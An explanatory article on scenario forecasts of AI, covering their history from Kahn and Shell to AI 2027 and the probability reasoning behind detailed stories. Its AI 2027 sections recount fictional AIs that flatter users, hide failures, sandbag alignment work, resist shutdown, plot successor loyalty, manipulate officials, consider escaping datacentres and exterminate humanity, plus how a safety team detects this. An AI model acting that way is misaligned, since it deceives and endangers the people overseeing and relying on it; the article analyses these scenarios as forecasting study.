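# Scenario forecasts of artificial intelligence and brain emulation: how they are built and how well they predict

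## What a scenario forecast is

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, which its authors offer at least partly as a prediction. In such an account, a company might finish a new system one month and a rival government might react a few months later. The story continues to an ending, or to more than one if it branches. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about advanced artificial intelligence, published online. Other writers have worked out future histories of brain emulation, the copying of a brain into a computer.

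Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, collected claims from the planning literature about what a scenario is and found much more agreement than planners tend to admit. They defined a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future, belonging to a set of stories that planners prepare as meaningful alternatives to one another. Under this definition, none of the stories has to be likely. A scenario forecast adds a claim of likelihood. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, used the term on the Lawfare podcast and described the story as one of many possible futures, but the one that seemed most likely to the team.

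### The events that the stories lead up to

Most AI scenarios lead up to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term people use loosely. *AI 2027* uses it to mean, roughly, an AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a higher threshold. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters who worked on *AI 2027*, defined it in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* as AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Two forecasters who seem to disagree about dates may only be predicting different levels of capability.

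Progress towards either comes partly from more training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *AI 2027* puts training compute at 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, about 67 times as many. The rest of the progress comes from better algorithms, which produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms.

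Finding better algorithms is cognitive work, so an AI could do some of it. If one week of research with AI help brings as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it, research is running 50% faster. The faster research may then produce a better AI, which speeds up the research again. People call this loop AI that automates AI research. It strongly affects the timeline of a scenario, in which little happens for years and then a great deal happens in a few months.

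Brain emulation is a different route to machine intelligence. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's components and internal causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain does. A program that has only learned to imitate someone's conversation is not an emulation, however good the imitation.

### A date, a spread of dates, and a story

Suppose someone asks three forecasters when AGI will arrive. The first answers "2030", which is a point forecast. It is easy to remember and check, but the listener learns nothing about how sure the forecaster is.

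The second gives a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of belief over the possible dates. The numbers here are invented:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later, or never | 45% | |

The mode is the most likely date, which in this table is 2027, with 20%. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, which here is 2030, when the running total rises from 45% to 55%. The same person can consistently call 2027 the most likely year and give about even odds that the event happens by 2030. Forecasts for new technology often have a median later than the mode, because an invention cannot arrive before today but can arrive decades late.

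A story set in the modal year will therefore tend to place events too early, and in this example its author sees an 80% chance that the year is wrong. Many readers missed this about *AI 2027*. Its team added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, had suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

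The third forecaster tells a dated story. In March 2027 an AI takes over a company's programming. In June a foreign government steals the AI. In October the company, under pressure from the theft, rushes to build the AI's successor and reaches AGI. The story covers only one of the possible dates, so in that respect it carries less information than the table. But only the story commits its author to an order of events and to a reason why one leads to the next.

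Stories of this kind need milestones, which are defined capabilities or events whose arrival can be dated. One milestone used by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a policy research group, is the arrival of AI agents that can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold. "AI transforms research" would be too vague to date. Stories may also have branch points, where one decision or event leads to two or more continuations. If a government in the story has a 60% chance of halting a project in 2028 and a 40% chance of letting it run, the author can write both continuations.

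Whether to trust the percentages depends on the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them happen. A single story is nearly useless as a test of calibration. An uneventful 2027 would not refute the second forecaster, who gave that outcome 80%, and AGI in 2027 would not prove that the third had good judgment. Testing calibration requires many separate claims, each with a stated probability.

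A "most likely story" can also go wrong if its author chooses the most likely event at every step, as Lifland explained to AXRP. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. In any given month, nothing extraordinary will probably happen, so the author writes 36 quiet months in a row. But the chance of three years that quiet is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%, so the story would be wrong about two times in three even though every step was the best guess. The author could instead include some shocks, but each would be individually improbable and give critics an easy target. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably had too few.

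### From nuclear war to oil to AI

The modern scenario began with people who had to plan for events that had never happened. The RAND Corporation grew out of a US Air Force project to forecast the character of future intercontinental war. Herman Kahn joined it in 1947 and founded another think tank, the Hudson Institute, in 1961, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. The word "scenario" seems to have come from Hollywood, where it meant an outline for a film. A blog essay, Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), credits Leo Rosten, a screenwriter who also worked for RAND, with borrowing it.

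Kahn argued for the method because thermonuclear wars are, fortunately, "unexperienced events", so planners had no past ones to study and had to invent case histories. *The Future of Scenarios* (Galison, 2014) retells one in which a Soviet general assures Khrushchev that pressing three hundred buttons gives a good chance of destroying America with impunity. Khrushchev worries that the officer ordered by telephone to fire will complain of a bad line and, when threatened, thank him warmly for the order not to fire. The story is a joke, but it shows that writing out a scene makes planners consider whether the officer will obey, which a calculation of missile strengths leaves out.

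Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, described scenarios as attempts to set out a hypothetical sequence of events in some detail, which could give the analyst a feeling for "branching points dependent upon critical choices". Kahn answered the complaint that scenarios might be divorced from reality by saying that a scenario is "not used as a predictive device". Kahn also did not want analysts to consider only the most plausible cases, because history often takes turns that observers would have found implausible beforehand and sometimes still find implausible afterwards.

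Pierre Wack, a planner at the French arm of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, knew Kahn's approach and wanted to try it in business. In 1965 Shell had introduced a computerised system for planning six years ahead, which in effect assumed that existing trends would continue. But Shell's long-range studies suggested that oil would shift from a buyers' to a sellers' market. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalled that the first attempts failed. The French team took two uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether France would liberalise its oil regime, and combined them to get four futures. These were tidy but led only to obvious, conflicting strategies. A later set of four, for Shell's top management, was internally consistent but still gave the managers nothing to act on.

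It helped to separate what was really uncertain from what was already settled but had not yet shown its effects. Wack illustrated this with a monsoon. If heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Both the order and the dates can be predicted because the rain has already fallen and the speed of the river is known. For oil, Wack's team found that Iran's reserves would shrink rapidly relative to production under every one of their scenarios. Iran would therefore want to stop expanding output and push up the price. This was a good argument about what would happen and why, but it did not give a date.

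The introduction to Wack's article credits Shell's management with being ready for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. That is Shell's side of the story, and the later record is more mixed. In *Living in the Futures* (2013), Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, report that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the company came close to ending its scenario work at least three times. Shell's process spread anyway, and they cite a US government report which estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed followed or derived from it.

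AI researchers took up the form for a reason closer to Kahn's than to Shell's. They too were arguing about something with no precedent, and much of the argument was abstract. AI Impacts, a small research group, began collecting "vignettes", short and concrete future histories of AI. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) invited people to an online event that Kokotajlo and Katja Grace ran that June. Participants would write a future history, read each other's and criticize the implausible parts ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), then revise their own and repeat. The first purpose listed in AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) is to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions, especially stories in which humanity dies out and stories in which a proposed safety measure works.

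If someone believes in a certain kind of catastrophe but still can't, after several drafts, write a scenario of it that holds up to readers' criticism, they have reason to doubt the belief. A scenario that does hold up is weaker evidence in the belief's favor, because a good writer can make many incompatible futures sound plausible.

In the jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo recalled that many workshop participants wrote ordinary fiction about a day in a character's life in some future year. Others, including Kokotajlo, started from the present and attached dates to events. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and so on. This piece became *What 2026 looks like* (2021). Kokotajlo said that working forwards in this way turns up consequences that abstract thinking misses. For instance, while writing an unpublished scenario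 at OpenAI, Kokotajlo realised that once one company pulls ahead, its rivals gain a motive to call for safety regulation.

### Predicting, exploring and recommending

People had used scenarios for different purposes before applying them to AI. Wilkinson and Kupers describe an American school that came to attach probabilities to outcomes, despite Kahn's disclaimer, and a French school around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel that cared more about what should happen. Shell avoided both approaches and asked only that its stories be plausible. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a much-cited guide, similarly sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target.

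Recent AI scenarios include clear examples of prediction, exploration and recommendation. *AI 2027* is a prediction, and its team wrote that "our goal is predictive accuracy". CFG built an exploratory set of AI futures for policymakers by combining nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a binding international safety agreement exists, and calls the results "not predictive". In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, a plan in story form in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

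How a scenario can fail depends on its purpose. A prediction fails if events turn out differently. A set of exploratory scenarios can't fail in that way, but it is a poor set if none of them resembles what happens. A recommendation can be good advice even if the world it describes never comes about.

One text often serves more than one purpose, as the 2006 guide allows. This is hard to avoid in a long story, because planning requires predicting how other people will respond, and a prediction soon reaches a decision that could go either way. The goal of *AI 2027* was prediction, but it also contains some exploration. In its second ending, the leading company slows down. Lifland told AXRP that the team considered the other ending more likely and wrote this one partly to find out what success would look like. They tried for a while to write a version with a long slowdown but couldn't come up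 with one that seemed realistic, and that failure may be the text's most interesting result.

*AI 2040* mixes assumption and prediction more openly. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story because the authors decided it would, while every other country behaves as they think it really would, and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. A sceptic therefore contradicts them by saying that China would refuse the deal, but not by saying that no American president would act like this.

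## How AI 2027 is built, year by year and branch by branch

*AI 2027* took its team more than a year to write. Eli Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, the founder of an AI policy group, joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student, worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Lifland told AXRP that the version the team published on 3 April 2025 kept many features of the first draft.

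### Writing forwards, then starting again

The team began at the present day and kept asking what would happen next. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, "many times" according to the PDF edition of *AI 2027*. Starting over is useful because, if a chapter set in 2027 leads to an outcome the writers don't believe, the mistake may be in something they assumed about 2025.

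They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games that simulate the development of AGI. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people that starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just automated coding and China has stolen the AI. The team chose that starting point because it was the last moment in the story that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most games ended with superintelligence, though the AI followed human intentions in only some of them, and a few games escalated to a third world war.

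More than 100 people commented on the drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work. Scott Alexander's rewrite came last, after similar rewrites of a few earlier drafts. The team credits him with the fun parts of the story.

Writing a scenario one step at a time tends to make events happen too fast. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one author's opinion essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, compares the method to planning a building project by imagining each next step. People who plan that way usually finish late because they leave out whatever goes wrong. The essay adds that some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, could speed AI up, but others, such as a war over Taiwan or firm regulation, could slow it down by much more.

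### Which details the team believed

Lifland said the team aimed to make the story as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail. On the biggest questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned (have goals their developers did not intend) and how far the government would get involved, they tried to write what they thought most likely. For finer details, they had to pick outcomes they knew were improbable. For example, they listed a range of hypotheses about the AIs' goals and used the most likely one, to which Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

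The numerical forecasts published alongside the story influenced it less than a reader might expect. The team estimated computing power early, copied the figures into the story, and could adjust them later without changing much else. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later and mainly explained the team's existing reasoning. They affected the spacing of the milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028, or making the takeoff (the period from automated coding to superintelligence) twice as slow, would have required extensive rewriting.

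Between the summer of 2024 and publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that the team left the story's takeoff in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change".

Something similar happened with the number of leading companies. The story has one leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, with rivals three to nine months behind. When the team began, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed there would still be one leader in 2027. Close to publication, the race looked tighter. Lifland told AXRP that they kept the single leader because a big change has "ripple effects" throughout the scenario, and that a close race now seemed more likely.

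So on both points the published text partly reflects what the team believed in 2024. A long causal story is much harder to revise than a table of probabilities, because each event depends on the ones before it.

### Chapters, figures and notes

AI 2027 covers mid-2025 to the end of 2026 in five chapters of several months each, then has one chapter for each month from January to October 2027. After that, the story splits into two endings. The race ending reaches 2030 in five more chapters, three of which cover a year each. The slowdown ending takes fifteen chapters and continues month by month until November 2028.

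A panel beside the text of *AI 2027* lists figures describing the world in each period. For 2026, it gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue and $40 billion in computing costs. It also shows AI drawing 38 gigawatts of power worldwide at peak and using 33 gigawatts in the United States, or 2.5% of the country's power capacity.

Some of the most checkable predictions are in footnotes. For example, the team expected the AI agents of mid-2025 to score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores 70%. In longer, expandable notes, the team defines terms and argues for the choices in the story. The team has also added dated corrections to these notes. In one from December 2025, they explain that they replaced a graph because they had generated the original curve incorrectly.

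### From unreliable assistants to automated research

In the story's mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, but they often bungle the job. OpenBrain then builds the world's largest datacentres, which will let it train a model with 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, 500 times as many as GPT-4 (rounded up to a thousand in the text). It focuses on models that are good at AI research, hoping to pull away from its competitors. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic research 50% faster.

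In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and begins to centralize its AI research around one company, DeepCent. Late in the year, OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much. Junior programmers struggle to find work, the stock market rises 30% that year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

OpenBrain keeps its next model, Agent-2, to itself. In February 2027 China steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The White House retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which automates coding. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The progress multiplier, meaning how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it, rises steeply:

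| Chapter | OpenBrain's best model | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. This makes research only four times faster, because coding is just one part of it. Somebody still has to choose good experiments, and running them takes computing time.

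Overall progress speeds up even less, because the June multiplier of 10 applies only to the half of progress that comes from algorithms. Computing power keeps growing at its usual pace. Averaging 10 for algorithms and 1 for computing power gives 5.5, and AI 2027 puts the total speed-up at about 5.

The team also dated four milestones, on the assumption that OpenBrain keeps racing:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Gap |
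|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 | 5 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 3 months |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 1 month |

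The order of these four milestones follows from their definitions. Each includes the one above it, so two could arrive together but none could arrive before the one above it. AI 2027 does predict the date of the first milestone and that the gaps between them will shrink. It also makes riskier predictions about the order of other events, for instance that China will steal a leading model before anyone has automated coding, and that the American government will take part in running the company only after AI has surpassed human researchers.

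### Why the later chapters are less certain

AI 2027 warns at the end of its 2026 chapters that everything up to that point is "substantially more grounded than what follows". This is partly because 2026 was closer and partly because the team changed its method. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and test scores. From 2027, the AIs in the story speed up the research that produces better AIs, so the team had to guess how much these trends would accelerate.

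Errors in that guess compound. Suppose a step would take a year of research at human pace. With a multiplier of 4 it takes three months, and with a multiplier of 2 it takes six. In the slower case, the next, better AI arrives three months later, so it also starts speeding up the following step later.

During 2027, the story's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The team called this roughly their median guess for how long the change would take, but thought it could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The chapter heading "September 2027" therefore suggests far more precision than the team intended.

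AI 2027 gives a second warning in its October 2027 section, just before the story divides. By then the authors are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They still gave specific moves because they thought the project would lose much of its value if they wrote only that a cleverer system would find some way to win.

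### The leaked memo and the vote

The branch point results from a failure of alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up its failures, but it isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4's training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and has rewarded honesty only where OpenBrain could check it. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown. Asked by OpenBrain to help design its successor, it plots to make that successor loyal to itself.

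In September the safety team finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment research when random noise is added to them. Noise should make them worse, so Agent-4 may have been putting effort into doing that work badly. Detectors that read the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. The researchers write a memo about these findings. AI 2027 concedes in a footnote that in reality such scheming could very plausibly go unnoticed, in which case there would be no memo and no decision to make.

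In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain has become too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives to manage the project.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the project depends on a system that may be working against it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a slowdown would give up America's lead. The chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and closer monitoring. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4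 to slow down.

### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4's goals haven't changed. In November 2027 Agent-4 completes Agent-5, whose only purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. China is now three months behind and offers major concessions in return for a pause. The President refuses because America is winning. By the end of the year Agent-5 is advising senior officials, and AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control.

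In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones where AIs direct the building of factories, and by the end of the year these factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two sides agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve everybody, but like the two AIs that design it, it doesn't serve humans. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that humans are in the way of its expansion and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

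The long delay before the killing is deliberate. Lifland explained that the AIs in the story are in no hurry and wait until they are extremely likely to survive without people.

### The slowdown ending

In this branch, the committee at first leaves Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory through which its copies communicate. The company brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, five times the expertise it had before. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies cannot coordinate their answers and contradict each other, and OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down.

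Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, which makes it much weaker. It speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To protect the American lead over China, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to close the five leading American AI projects after OpenBrain's and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises the company's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 the researchers have tried many training methods, read the resulting models' reasoning, and found a method that gives the next model, Safer-2, the goals they intended.

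The race with China continues despite the slowdown. In February the President rejects the option of a deal, and in April OpenBrain builds Safer-4, a superintelligence. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so the slowdown delays it by about four months.

In July DeepCent-2, China's misaligned AI, secretly offers to betray its government in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 agrees and reports the whole conversation to the White House. The public sees only a peace treaty, under which both countries will replace their chips with new ones that run Consensus-1. The arms race ends the same way in the other branch, but there neither AI is on a human side. The American Vice President wins the election in November. Around 2030 a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese government, and most countries join a world government under obvious American control.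 Humanity survives and begins to settle the solar system, but a tiny group of people controls the AIs.

### Why a safer ending was hard to write

The team wrote the race ending first, by following what seemed most plausible, and then returned to the same branch point to look for a more hopeful outcome. Lifland said on AXRP that they also had two endings because readers might have thought the team more confident than it was if there were only one. The second ending took more work because, as a footnote to *AI 2027* explains, the team was trying to reach a good result from a difficult starting position.

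The team tried to write a longer slowdown but failed, mostly for political reasons. The published version works only if researchers can solve alignment in two or three months. If they needed much longer, America would have to give up its lead or persuade China to stop as well, and neither seemed believable so late in the story. Lifland said that all of the authors would agree that the people in the slowdown ending could not be very confident that things would go well. The authors prefer slowing down to racing, but they don't endorse much of what follows that choice in the scenario. In 2026 the AI Futures Project released a much slower plan, which Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) would spread the development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

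The MIRI essay goes further and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Its author doubts that an American or Chinese leader would take misalignment so seriously. Leaders are used to managing people, and would probably ask for better oversight when they need a different kind of AI. The author expects that if one country stopped and went back to an older model, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, enthusiasts would take the models to a third country and continue there. The author also doubts that the 2028 election would go so calmly with a government this deeply involved in AI.

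*AI 2027* partly answers the first of these doubts. Its committee slows down largely because of public anger after the leak, so the leaders don't all need to understand the technical argument. But the slowdown then depends heavily on one newspaper story. The MIRI author expects many serious people to dismiss such a story as exaggerated, and points out that if 20% of Americans call AI the top problem, the vast majority still do not.

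They disagree most sharply about what Agent-4 would do before the vote. The MIRI author thinks it would foresee the danger of a shutdown, partly because it would have read *AI 2027*, and would copy itself out of the company's datacentres. Lifland argues that it would stay because the leading companies own most of the chips. An escaped AI would have little computing power and might get caught, while one that stayed could design its successor and end up advising the government. Lifland conceded that escape makes more sense for an AI that can't make its successor loyal, and nobody knows whether Agent-4 could. If it did escape, shutting down the copies at OpenBrain would no longer end the threat, and the slowdown ending would fail at its first step.

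The slowdown in *AI 2027* is also easier because a single company leads. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later scenario that Lifland credited to Steven Veld, gives OpenBrain two American rivals, each only one month behind. If OpenBrain paused for two or three months there, both would pass it. In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies agree to the President's merger in return for concessions, including a place for their leaders in the combined project. Companies about to take the lead would have much less reason to agree.

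## How probable a detailed story can be

Adding an event to a story can lower the story's probability but never raise it. This follows from the conjunction rule, which says that the chance of two things both happening cannot exceed the chance of either one alone. For example, "China steals a leading AI model in February 2027" is at most as probable as "China steals a leading AI model in 2027", because every future that fits the longer claim also fits the shorter one. Experiments show that people often judge the more detailed claim in such pairs to be more probable.

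The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given that A has happened. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening however the others turn out. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The most likely number of misses is two, though, and there is an 88% chance that at least seven steps happen.

### When the steps depend on one another

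The steps of a causal story are rarely independent. For example, each of the ten steps might have a 95% chance if AI turns out to be good at research and a 35% chance if it doesn't. If there is a 75% chance that AI will be good at research, each step still has an 80% chance overall (0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35%). But the chance that all ten happen is now about 45%, nearly all of it from the case where AI is good at research (0.75 × 0.95¹⁰).

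Lifland described a dependence of this kind on AXRP. If companies fully automate coding within a year, AI must have needed relatively little extra computing power and algorithmic progress to reach that point, and it will probably need relatively little more to reach superintelligence. Early automation of coding and a fast takeoff are therefore more likely to occur together than if they were independent.

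Dependence between steps can also make a story less likely. If the theft of an AI would probably frighten a government into halting the project, a story with both a theft and an uninterrupted project is less likely than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. In the extreme case, no two steps ever fail together. Five steps with an 80% chance each then can't all happen, because their 20% chances of failure add up to 100%, which means one of them always fails.

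How to combine the probabilities of a story's steps depends on whether each one already allows for the earlier steps. It does when a writer works forwards, as the *AI 2027* team did, and judges how likely each step is given the ones before it. Ten such steps at 80% each give the whole story a probability of 11%, however closely the steps depend on one another. Raising that figure because the steps are correlated would count the correlation twice.

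*Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, acknowledges that any detailed scenario has, in a purely mathematical sense, a "vanishingly small probability". It gives two reasons why such a scenario may still be likely enough to study. The way a few deep uncertainties resolve may determine most of the details, as AI's research ability did above, although there is often no way to test whether it does. Readers can also treat a detail as an example of similar ones, reading economic growth of 4% a year as "high growth". The scenario then covers a "thick slice" of futures that resemble it more than the other scenarios in the set. For instance, the exact 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* is very unlikely, but it is much more likely that some small group of officials and executives will see warning signs and carry on.

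### How to read a fork

A fork makes it easy to forget everything that had to happen before it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company finds signs of scheming in its best AI and a committee has to decide what to do. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the committee carries on and a 40% chance that it slows down. These numbers are invented, but the tree has the same shape as the one in *AI 2027*:

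| Future | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The committee meets and carries on | 30% × 60% | 18% |
| The committee meets and slows down | 30% × 40% | 12% |
| The committee never faces the choice | 100% − 30% | 70% |

The 60% and 40% for the two endings apply only if the world reaches the fork, and in this example it probably won't. The largest share of the probability, 70%, belongs to futures that the author didn't write. A reader who sees only two endings on the page may overlook those futures and divide all their belief 60 to 40. That split would be right only if the committee met, which would rule out the other futures.

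The 18% is also only the chance of the decision to carry on. Each later event in the story, such as a robot economy or a treaty, has its own probability given that decision, and each one added lowers the chance of the complete ending.

### The likeliest path and a typical path

Over 33 months, Lifland's 3% monthly chance of something extraordinary implies about a 63% chance of at least one such event. Yet a writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month includes no such events.

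The quiet story is the most probable single sequence, at about 37%. Any particular story with one shock, such as a shock in month 12, has a chance of only about 1.1%. But the shock could fall in any of 33 months, and those 33 stories together have a chance slightly above 37%. Stories with two or more shocks make up the remaining 26% or so. Because only one of the many possible stories has no shocks, the most probable story is calmer than most of the paths history could take.

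A writer who wants a typical path could roll dice for each month and include a shock whenever the 3% chance comes up. Stories written this way would average about one shock each. The writer would almost certainly choose the wrong shock and put it in the wrong month, but the story would have about the right amount of surprise.

### Why medians don't subtract

Forecasters often publish median dates for several milestones, but subtracting one date from another can give a badly wrong estimate of the time between them. On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of about 2032 for an automated coder, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Lifland's median was 2035 for AGI as *AI 2027* defines it, which the team now calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). These dates are three years apart, but Lifland's median for the time between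 the two milestones was only about 1.25 years.

The two figures are consistent. Lifland explained that the difference comes from adding two distributions with long tails, which a small invented example can show. Suppose the first milestone will take 2, 4 or 10 years, with equal chances, and the second will take another 1, 2 or 6 years, also with equal chances and regardless of how long the first took. The table gives the total time until the second milestone:

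| | 1 more year | 2 more years | 6 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First milestone after 2 years | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| First milestone after 4 years | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| First milestone after 10 years | 11 | 12 | 16 |

The median wait for the first milestone is 4 years and the median gap is 2, which add up to 6. But the median of the nine totals is 8 years, with four totals below it and four above. Subtracting the first milestone's median from 8 gives a gap of 4 years, twice the true median. A long delay in either step makes the total long, and a short wait in the other can't make up for it. Averages do add up (5⅓ + 3 = 8⅓), but forecasters rarely publish them, partly because a small chance of "never" makes an average date meaningless.

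If a fast first step always came with a fast second step, the only possible totals here would be 3, 6 and 16, and the medians would add up. Lifland thinks the two steps are correlated, but evidently not strongly enough to make the medians add up. Lifland's forecast for the time from automated coder to superintelligence had an even longer tail, with a median of two years and a one-in-five chance of more than about ten.

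No single story can match all of these medians. If the automated coder arrives in 2032 and TED-AI in 2035, the gap between them is more than twice Lifland's median. If TED-AI instead follows the coder by 15 months, it arrives in about 2033, well before Lifland's median date for it.

### The quarrel over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions based on four storylines about how the world might develop. In the A1 storyline, globalisation continues and economies grow fast. In A2, regions protect their own trade and culture, and technology spreads more slowly. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* called all 40 scenarios "equally valid with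 no assigned probabilities of occurrence". In the main version of A2, the world emits 30 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100, almost six times as much as in the main version of B1, a greener storyline.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001) that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. A planner who doesn't know whether the high figure is 1% or 30% likely can't tell how much to spend on preparing for it. Schneider accepted that the probabilities would be subjective, but thought experts could judge them better than the people using the scenarios could.

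The best argument on this side is that users will assign probabilities anyway, and will do it badly. Many later users of the IPCC scenarios counted them or assumed that every value in the range was equally likely. Counting gives arbitrary results because they depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The IPCC based its 40 scenarios on four storylines and sorted them into six groups, three of which were variants of the A1 storyline. Someone who counts groups gives A1 a 50% chance, while someone who counts storylines gives it 25%.

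Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They held that social systems differ fundamentally from natural ones, and that probabilities assigned in ignorance would only disguise expert opinion as knowledge. According to Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, they also pointed out that the variables cannot vary independently. Zero economic growth doesn't go with rapid technological change, for example, so drawing each variable separately from its own distribution can produce impossible combinations. Schneider responded to the point about social systems by saying that natural scientists,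 too, often have to estimate probabilities for systems they can't measure.

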